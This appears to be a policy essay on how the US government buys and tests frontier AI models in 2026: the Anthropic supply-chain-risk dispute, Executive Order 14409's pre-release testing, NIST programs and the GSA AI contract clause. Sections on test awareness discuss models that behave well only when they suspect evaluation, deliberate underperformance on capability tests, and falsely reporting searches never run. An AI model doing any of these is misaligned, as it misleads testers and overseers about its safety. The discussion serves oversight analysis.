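The August ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), but the second designation is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

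Much of the legal argument was about information asymmetry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, also wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation. He warned that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or shut down a model running on the department's systems, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivering it. Such a change is close to a Potemkin attribute, because inspecting the finished model may not reveal it.

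Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was the department's distrust of Anthropic, which she found rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She therefore ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She also pointed out that the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude with prompts that resemble real work, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss tampering. The tests might miss a rare enough flaw in any vendor's model, not only in Claude.

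The appeals court was more sympathetic to the department. At a hearing in May, a judge who later joined the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, ABC News reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

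A buyer that cannot check a product has good reason to care whether it trusts the seller, which supports the majority's position. But Anthropic's open refusal is weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage a model, because a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced its own deal, which covered classified networks. The department soon reached similar agreements with Google and xAI, according to The Intercept.

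Tillipman explains that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing laws and policies. The government interprets those laws and policies, so it largely decides what the limits mean. After protests by employees and users, OpenAI announced a new clause stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" might exempt information about Americans that the system produces while doing another task.

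OpenAI considers its technical controls the more important protection. It says it provides the model only through the cloud, monitors how the military uses it, and can update the software that blocks forbidden uses. If so, OpenAI has more power to stop a military use than Anthropic had, because Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. Tillipman asks who would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful use, and she thinks the January memo suggests the department's answer.

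Monitoring also affects who learns about failures. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so only the department could have counted Claude's mistakes on its networks. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

The request for "minimal refusal rates" comes from another document in the released records, which describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that rarely refuse. Both OpenAI and the department told Biddle that this document was a draft. OpenAI said the department had proposed the wording and removed it when the company objected, and the department said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI. A government lawyer had first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew this within hours and later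 said it was not the final one. The equivalent passage in the February 27 version is fully redacted. If OpenAI's account is right, the wording shows only what the department wanted.

### A buyer in a hurry

The credence-goods model assumes a buyer who wants quality but cannot observe it, and the January memo raises the possibility that the department will also be unwilling to wait for it. In the earlier example, if vendors sell at cost, the department gains 20 from the safe model and 10 from the unsafe one. Suppose the safe model arrives later, and each month of delay reduces the department's gain by 5. A two-month delay then eliminates the safe model's advantage, even if the department can tell the two models apart.

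Hegseth's ranking could therefore be right for some uses. But officials are likely to give too much weight to delays, which they can see and measure, because they may never see the harm from a badly aligned model.

The memo also weakens other remedies. A warranty, an audit or a right to inspect works only if a program office uses it, and an office ordered to move fast has less reason to. The department still cares about quality, since it tested each version of Claude before using it. But vendors can infer from the memo that extra months of safety work may lose them the sale, which could add to adverse selection.

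### Does the ban teach vendors to keep quiet?

In the credence-goods model, Anthropic was an expert seller that told a buyer its product was not good enough for one intended use, and the buyer then banned the seller. According to Judge Lin, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors "that have never raised" such concerns. Under disclosure theory, buyers should treat a seller's silence as a bad sign, but Hegseth counted it in the other vendors' favor.

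Michael's risk assessment also faulted Anthropic's leadership for questioning how the military used Claude during an operation. The assessment was referring to a comment that an unnamed executive made to another software vendor. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that the operation was right, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the appeals court has made it less certain what can get a contractor excluded.

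On the other reading, the dispute was about who decides and had little to do with safety evidence. Anthropic was free to tell the department that Claude was unreliable in autonomous weapons, and Hegseth called its concerns "understandable". The department rejected a contract that would have forbidden the use regardless of how officials judged the evidence. It argues that voters elect a president to command the military, that Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, and that company executives, who answer only to their owners, should not have a veto. It also argues that commanders need to know a tool will work when they need it, and could not easily keep track of different rules from every vendor. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues in the department's defense that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a vendor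 that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The distinction is sound in principle, because a contract could require a vendor to report everything it knows about a model's failures and still allow the government every lawful use. It fits the surveillance limit well, since that limit depended largely on Anthropic's views about law and democracy, but it fits the weapons limit less well, because the main reason for that limit was the evidence about reliability.

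A usage limit can also make a vendor's warning more believable. Any vendor can say that its model has weaknesses, but Anthropic gave up business over this weakness and estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A buyer that cannot check reliability should take such a costly warning seriously. The refusal is imperfect evidence, though, because it also reflected the company's values, and Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity.

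The ban will probably discourage public criticism and usage limits more than confidential reports of test results, which the 2025 agreements still call for. But vendors may not trust officials to treat a confidential report differently from criticism or a usage limit. A company that reports that its model is unfit for a task might expect officials to ask whether it will refuse to supply the model for that task, so some companies may find it safer not to run the test.

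### What the type of contract decides

Tillipman argues that judging what a promise in one of these deals is worth requires knowing what kind of contract contains it. The main kinds are as follows.

| How the department gets the model | Where the remedies come from | What usually happens in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Contract under the standard procurement rules | The Contract Disputes Act and standard clauses | The vendor keeps working and seeks money later |
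| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the parties negotiated | Whatever they agreed, since the Contract Disputes Act does not apply |
| Through another company's product | Partly the developer's commercial contract with that company | The developer's direct agreement with the government may not settle it |

Claude reached the military by two of these routes. Anthropic had an other transaction agreement with the department, but the military used Claude on classified networks through Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. The terms that governed Claude there could have been in a contract that the department was not a party to.

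When OpenAI announced its deal, it did not say which kind of contract it had signed. The released records suggest that it amended its July 2025 agreement. If that agreement was an other transaction agreement like Anthropic's, OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated.

Tillipman writes mostly about vendors that want to hold the government to a promise. Even a vendor with strong contractual rights usually has to wait months or years for a decision, and by then the military has already used the model. She concludes that technical controls may do more than contract terms, and that Congress and the courts should settle questions such as domestic surveillance.

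The same reasoning applies to a government buying safety from a vendor. If the department discovers after a year that a vendor skipped its tests, a refund will not undo the decisions that officials made with the model.

### When neither side can leave

A buyer that cannot observe quality can still threaten to switch suppliers, but only if it has an alternative. Michael told Vincent in September 2026 that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

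The ban showed how dependent the department was on Anthropic. Hegseth called the company a risk to national security, yet he ordered it to keep providing its services for up to six months. By September 10, more than six months after his announcement, the department had moved about 90% of the work on its classified systems to other models and expected to finish by the end of the month. Suppose a model is worth 10 a month to the department, and replacing it takes seven months. Cutting off the vendor at once would lose the department 70. It could credibly threaten to do so only over a problem that would do more than 70 in harm, so a vendor that cut back slightly on safety testing would have little reason to fear being cut off.

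The military's dependence on Claude also weakened Anthropic's threat to leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep using it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also suggested that the government might not let Anthropic leave. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another vendor, but a company that wanted to withdraw an unsafe model from military use immediately might not be able to.

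The department now buys from several vendors, so it can more easily drop any one of them. But in the 2011 experiment, a choice of sellers did not make sellers more careful, because buyers could compare only what they could see. Michael praised the replacements to Vincent, saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than either.

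## Government testing of frontier models before release: Executive Order 14409

Maven's users could tell which model was faster, but they could not easily notice dangers that rarely appear. Government specialists could look for such dangers before anyone buys a model, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a program for testing frontier models before release. The tests mainly measure how well a model can hack. They could show a defense office how dangerous a model would be if an attacker used it, but they show much less about how it would behave in the office's own work.

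### What the order set up

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design the testing program. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks.

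The agencies first had to develop classified benchmarks for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

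The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access. Under it, a developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners get the model before the public does so that they can strengthen their systems.

| Step | Who decides | Can the developer decline? |
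|---|---|---|
| Designing the benchmarks | The agencies | It has no formal role |
| Labeling a model "covered" | The NSA's director | No |
| Asking whether an unfinished model would be covered | The developer | Yes |
| Giving the government up to 30 days' access | The developer | Yes |
| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and the government | Yes |

The order also rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license for new models.

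Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objected that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). But the NSA could hardly run its benchmarks on an unreleased model without access to it. If a developer stayed out of the program, its model would probably get the label only after release, too late for the test to give advance warning.

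An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases. The program therefore avoids much of the delay the draft could have caused, but it gives testers a third of the time.

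### What has happened since

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final version with companies the next day but did not plan to publish it, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

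People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more accurate, because further training can change a model, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

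The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A defense office can test such a model freely after release, so it loses little information from the exclusion. But attackers may be able to get the model before anyone in government has examined it.

The public does not know whether any model has gone through the program. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that many conversations with companies were under way. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his comments did not establish that the program was fully operational. "Access" could mean several things, from using a company's online service to running a model inside a government system.

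Refusing to take part may be harder than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a license. The think tank strongly criticizes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

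This kind of pressure helps a buyer by making it harder for a careless vendor to avoid the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns that a voluntary program could have gaps if major developers declined to join. But a developer that does not know which test results might delay its product has good reason to tell the testers only what they ask.

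### The related work at NIST

The government was already testing frontier models before the order, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later signed agreements too, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

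CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June, officials told it to pause public reports while the administration carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible. He said its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, help businesses avoid unsafe products. A classified finding cannot help buyers who lack a clearance, and it does little damage to a vendor's public reputation.

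In July another part of NIST launched a public testing service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), designed to keep test questions out of models' training data. An organization with data that nobody else has can submit it along with a task, and developers can volunteer their models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data in a closed environment and publishes each model's name and scores, with a measure of uncertainty.

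A defense office might submit old supply requests to such a service and learn which model drafts the best plans, without showing the requests to any vendor. AITE is still far from offering this at scale. It started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST (2026) plans to accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models in the first phase. The first three tests all involve analyzing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST intends to make the service secure enough for controlled unclassified information, but that would still rule out intelligence reports.

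AITE would mostly help the office learn sooner what it would have learned by using the model. That is useful before signing a contract, but AITE would not reveal rare failures.

### What a model can do and how it will behave

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. A behavior test measures what the model tends to do in use. For example, a tester might ask a model to collect some files and see whether it breaks into a folder after being denied access.

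A single success proves that a model has a capability. If it breaks into the test network once, the testers know it can do so, regardless of how often it would try. Good behavior is harder to establish, because a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still behave badly in the next conversation or in a situation the testers did not think of.

Executive Order 14409 is mainly about capability. Its benchmarks test hacking, and the threshold separates models that are very good at it, called covered models, from the rest. The label therefore doesn't show whether a model is safe. A military cyber unit might even prefer a covered model, while an office that summarizes reports might have little use for one.

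Such a test could miss the difference between the two vendors from the first example. Both models could get the same score on a hacking benchmark despite Vendor A's extra safety work, so the office would still have no reason to pay more for A's.

The test closes part of the information gap. Hacking ability is a credence attribute because most buyers could never measure it, but the NSA has specialists who can. A buyer that knows a model is good at hacking can limit its access to networks and monitor it more closely. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about their training data and the results of their own adversarial tests. Their answers could reveal some Potemkin attributes, but the order does not require companies to answer.

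A program office can use the test results only if it sees them. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention the officials who buy models. The NSA belongs to the same department as most military program offices and could share its findings with them, though some of those offices may lack the clearances to read them.

Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum that addresses model behavior more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The classified hacking benchmarks would not show whether a model meets this requirement. The memorandum also tells the agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

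The government could use the 30 days to test behavior as well. To be fairly sure of catching a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, testers would need to run about 30 million, or a million a day. They could probably automate that with enough computing power. But they would also need conversations that resemble military work closely enough to provoke the failure, and a reliable way to recognize it.

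### Models that notice tests

Even a large behavior test can mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release model had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model does what people intend.

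The model may have behaved well whether or not it suspected a test, so the figure does not show that suspicion caused the good behavior. Tests mislead when a model behaves differently under suspicion and is suspicious more often in tests than in real use. If it were equally suspicious in both, the tests would still show how it behaves in use, because they would include any effect of suspicion.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations, the testers will see misbehavior in 0.04% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 0.9% of them, more than 20 times the rate in the test.

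In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected standard emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

Volkswagen's staff designed software to fool regulators, and the company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. But an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests than in real work without anyone at the vendor intending it. In that case, no engineer has a fraud to report, and the vendor can honestly certify that its model passed.

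A flawed model may also be harder to detect than the Volkswagens that cheated on emissions tests. Those cars polluted heavily in ordinary driving, so a few road trips were enough to raise suspicion. A model's rare failure might not appear in a million real conversations. For more common failures, the nearest equivalent of a road test is to replay real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, or to have buyers test the model on their own work.

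A model that recognized a capability test could in principle underperform on purpose, in which case a low hacking score would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability. A high score would still be informative, since a model cannot fake a successful break-in.

### How far a clean result should move a buyer

Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw in their behavior, and the flawed ones pass the government's test nine times in ten because they notice it. Models without the flaw always pass. Of 1,000 models, 500 are flawed and 450 of those pass, along with all 500 sound ones. The chance that a model that passes is flawed is therefore

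450 / (450 + 500) ≈ 47%

Before the test, the buyer put the chance that the model was safe at 50%, and a clean result should barely raise that estimate. In the earlier lemons example, the buyer would pay up to 70 for an untested model. After a clean result, it should pay at most about 72, which is still less than the 80 that the safe vendor needs to stay in the market.

The next table shows how the result depends on the test and on what the buyer believed beforehand.

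| Share of flawed models that pass | Chance that a passing model is flawed, if half of all models are | The same, if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |

A failure would be much more informative than a pass. Sound models never fail in this example, so a failure proves that a model is flawed, and the test would catch 50 of the 500 flawed models. That alone makes the test worth running, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

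Repeating the test would help if each result were independent. A flawed model would pass ten independent tests in a row about 35% of the time, and the chance that a model with ten passes is flawed would fall to 26%. But if nine in ten flawed models always recognize this kind of test, those models will pass every time. The first round would catch the rest, and more rounds would leave the chance that a passing model is flawed at 47%, so the testers would need a different kind of test.

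### The case for classified, in-house testing

Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training their models on the questions. If they did, a good score would show only that the model had been trained on the answers. A hacking benchmark may also contain working attacks, which criminals could use if it were published. Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if the testers have to keep information about it confidential.

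The NSA also knows things about cyberattacks that a private assessor does not. Budd, who wants CAISI to keep publishing, calls the NSA's expertise and resources "critical". Government testers avoid the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's auditors lenient. A researcher at the think tank IAPS welcomed the classified benchmarks as a step toward a more systematic approach to security risks from frontier models.

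These arguments support keeping the questions secret, but not the framework itself. Tech Policy Press compares the order with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where regulators publish some criteria, take public comment and keep records that courts or independent experts can later review. A tester can also hide its data and still publish its rules and scores, as AITE shows. Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be deciding which companies get a head start while the rules stay private.

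In-house testers may have reasons to be lenient. The NSA both tests models and uses them. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the agency has been using a version of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia and other countries. An agency that wants a model soon may be reluctant to report a problem that would delay it. But it also has good reason to find flaws that would put its own networks at risk.

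### Research centers as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, the office responsible may be the last to notice, and no outside expert can correct the mistake. The director must consult other officials, and Axios reported that several of them will take part in the reviews, but they all work for the same administration.

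The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. Universities, other nonprofits and companies run these centers for government agencies under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which produced the 1987 study of weapon warranties. A center would examine the model and report to the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The government already authorizes cloud services in a similar way.

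The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so the centers do not rely on money from the developers they would assess. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* describes their close relationship with the sponsoring agency as a source of expertise and independent advice, but a center that relies on the government may still hesitate to tell its main customer that a benchmark is poor. The federation's plan would therefore remove the conflict of interest with developers and reduce the one with the government.

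The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time may be the tighter limit, because if a center needed ten days to write and discuss its report, only 20 of the 30 days would remain for testing. The order also provided no new money, so the work would have to compete with the centers' existing projects.

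The order sets no criteria for trusted partners. In a second proposal, the federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria, so that a company could see whether it qualifies for early access.

Separating the two roles would make the program's decisions more credible, but the centers would start with the same question about hacking. To help an office choose between Vendor A and Vendor B, the government would also have to ask the centers to test the models' behavior and share the results with the office.

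## Contract terms for AI safety: the GSA clause and the Senate reporting bill

A defense office can write a right to test into its own contract instead of waiting for government specialists to share their test results. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, included such a right in a standard clause for AI contracts in October 2026. The clause also requires vendors to give notice when they weaken a model's safeguards. A Senate bill described the same month would require the Pentagon's largest AI contractors to report security incidents and worrying model behavior. But most of these duties begin only when a vendor notices a problem, so vendors that don't look for problems will have little to report.

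### From the March draft to the clause in force

GSA buys mainly for civilian agencies. In March, it released the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft applied to any AI that a contractor supplied or used under the contract. It banned foreign AI and let the government use the system for any lawful purpose, much like the "any lawful use" terms in defense contracts. It also prohibited models from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies.

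Contractors objected strongly, and GSA published a second draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that this draft dropped the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals, and softened the ban on foreign AI. But the new draft was stricter about the "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order and require models to be truthful and politically neutral. Vendors now had to "ensure" that their models followed the principles, rather than just make "commercial efforts" to follow them, as the March draft had required.

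The second draft received more than 75 comments. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). BSA, a software trade association, called the principles infeasible to implement. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but asked for a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden.

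The final version took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", which departs from GSA's regulations and remains in force until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it applies only when the government is buying AI and omits most of the earlier language about unbiased AI. It mostly keeps the terms that help a buyer learn about hidden quality.

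| Term | March draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the buyer | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | Right to run automated tests kept |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Within 7 days |
| Access to a successor model | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | Kept |
| Documentation on request | Existing documents on testing, limits and known biases | Kept, including methods of testing for bias |
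| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor pays to remove the model | If it broke the "unbiased AI" principles | After termination for cause, up to 25% of the order |
| Vendor reports its own violations | No such duty | Within 72 hours, if material |

### Tests the vendor cannot prepare for

Under the March draft, the government could test the live system whenever it liked without having to reveal its questions, and the vendor had to supply tools to automate the tests. The final clause lets the government assess a model's safety, truthfulness, bias and any other factor it chooses.

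Secret test questions keep the answers out of training data. They also make it harder for a vendor to focus only on the tasks the government will measure, because the vendor does not know which tasks those are. Testing the live system protects the government against a vendor that wins the contract with one model and later substitutes a cheaper one.

Automation allows much larger tests. A trial of 1,000 prompts could not distinguish Vendor A's model from Vendor B's, which fails a hundred times as often. With 300,000 prompts, B's model would have a 95% chance of at least one serious failure and A's about 3%. That would be enough to choose between them if the prompts resembled the office's real work and software could recognize a serious failure. The office would also want to run the test before signing, but the clause gives it the right to test only once there is a contract.

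A vendor that runs the model on its own servers receives every test question, so the questions could leak into its training data. The March draft addressed this by treating benchmarks as government data, which vendors could not use for training. But a buyer would struggle to detect a violation, so replacing the questions regularly would be wise.

Vendors can reasonably complain that they cannot contest a test they have never seen. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring the government to reveal its benchmarks when it took action against a vendor over bias. The final clause also lets agencies test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know exactly what that meant, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). A vendor cannot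 work toward a standard it does not understand, so an office that keeps its test questions secret should still define what counts as a failure.

### When the model changes

A model can become less safe after the office has tested it. Under the clause, the vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. In the March draft, the seven days started when the vendor identified the change, and the notice had to explain the change's purpose and how the vendor had evaluated it.

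Suppose an update to A's model makes it fail as often as B's, and the office has 10 million conversations a year. In seven days the office would have about 190,000 conversations and two serious failures. If A took 60 days to discover the effect and then used its full seven days to give notice, the office would have about 18 failures before it heard of the problem. A vendor that never measured the effect of its updates might never have to give notice. The duty to warn in *Boyle* has the same weakness.

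The duty also covers only changes for the worse. If B's model was poor from the start, B has nothing to report. Notice can therefore limit moral hazard after signing, but it does not help an office choose the better vendor.

Access to a successor model is more useful because the office can check the model itself. The March draft told vendors to use "reasonable effort" to give the government both the old and new models for at least 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. It also let agencies export their past conversations in a standard format. These terms would make it practical to replay real conversations on the new model, the method that worked best for Williams and colleagues. A year's records would be enough to tell a successor like B's model from one like A's.

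In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice, early access and buyer-run tests, but warns that they may lack GSA's bargaining power. Even under GSA's version, the vendor can apparently still retire the old model if the new one does badly. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace Claude on its classified systems, so an office might learn in 30 days that the new model was worse and then have to use it for another five months.

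### Results and efforts

Agencies can ask vendors for documents that demonstrate compliance. In the March draft, these covered known limitations, performance measurements and methods of testing for violations of the "unbiased AI" principles. The government could not disclose confidential material unless the law required it, which should ease the fear of competitors that made small vendors cautious in their FactSheets. The June draft added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

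In the draft, GSA asked for "existing commercial documentation", so a vendor that had never searched for rare failures would not have had to start. Will reports that in the final clause GSA still asks for testing methods tied to the principles, although it deleted the list of them. An office worried about rare failures would do better to ask every vendor how many conversations it examined, how it chose them and how many serious failures it found.

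Both drafts also required systems to keep a record of how they reached an answer. The March draft required this record to include links to the sources a model had used, with relevant excerpts. Such a record can turn a credence attribute into an experience attribute. An analyst may never notice that a summary cites an invented source, but can check the source if the citation has to include a link. The record could also expose "calculator hacking" if it showed that the model had never run the search it reported. An automatic log of the model's actions would be more reliable evidence than a summary the model wrote itself.

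GSA's most important concession may be that vendors no longer have to "ensure" that a model follows the principles, including truthfulness, as the June draft required. The final clause asks for "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. Under the June draft, an agency could have shown a violation just by finding enough untruthful answers. It now has to show that the vendor did not try hard enough, and testing the model cannot establish that because effort is a Potemkin attribute, one that cannot be detected in the finished product.

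Industry had good reason to object to "ensure". Every current model makes some false statements, so every vendor would have been in violation from the first day, and officials could have chosen whom to punish. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even the final wording leaves some room for officials to pressure a vendor politically. A maximum failure rate on a defined set of tasks would avoid both problems, because a vendor could meet it and the office could check it without knowing how hard the vendor had tried.

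### Suspension and the cost of removal

The drafts allowed an agency to suspend a model until the vendor had fixed its performance, which implies that the agency had found something wrong. The final clause allows suspension "at any time". This suits a buyer of credence goods because the buyer can act on a suspicion it cannot yet prove. An agency could also use the power for reasons unrelated to safety, and an office with no other model ready would have none to use during a suspension.

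Under both drafts, a vendor could have had to pay "reasonable decommissioning costs", the cost of removing its system, if the agency ended the contract because the vendor had violated the "unbiased AI" principles. Inventing sources might have violated the principle of truthfulness, but a vendor would not have been liable under this term for a model that broke into other computers while telling the truth about politics and history.

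The final clause caps these costs at 25% of the affected order when an agency terminates for cause. Because GSA has removed the principles from most of the text, the liability may now extend to other violations, such as failing to report a weakened safeguard. But under this term the vendor still pays only for removing the model, not for the harm it did.

The cap also keeps the deterrent small. Take the earlier vendor that could save $20 million by skipping safety work on a $200 million contract. If the contract were a single order, the most the vendor could owe for removal would be $50 million. With the same 2 percentage points of added risk and one failure in four traced to the vendor, the expected cost of skipping the work would be

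0.02 × 0.25 × $50 million = $250,000

Losing the rest of the contract would probably hurt the vendor more, as long as the agency was willing to end it.

### Duties that follow the data

Agencies often buy a model through another company, so the clause has to cover the model's developer too. The March draft made the main contractor responsible for every company that provided the AI, even one with no part in the contract. Pullin and colleagues point out that such a company might not know it was supporting a federal contract.

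GSA then narrowed the duty to cover only subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors and must document the vetting, partly with the subcontractors' own attestations, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley (2026).

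Nvidia's principle suits the clause's main purpose of protecting data, because a company that never receives the data cannot leak it. It works badly for safety, because a model's developer knows how the model was trained and where it failed. If a reseller runs another company's open-weight model on its own servers, the developer never receives government data and has no duty under the clause to report a flaw it discovers. The reseller must give notice but may know nothing about the flaw.

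The data rules can also prevent the developer from learning about failures. Both drafts limited human review of government data and prohibited vendors from training on it. An agency needs this protection because its prompts may reveal what it is planning. But then only the agency can count the failures, as with Claude on the military's networks. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told Will that the government is still working out how to protect its information without undermining the product.

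### Defense equivalents

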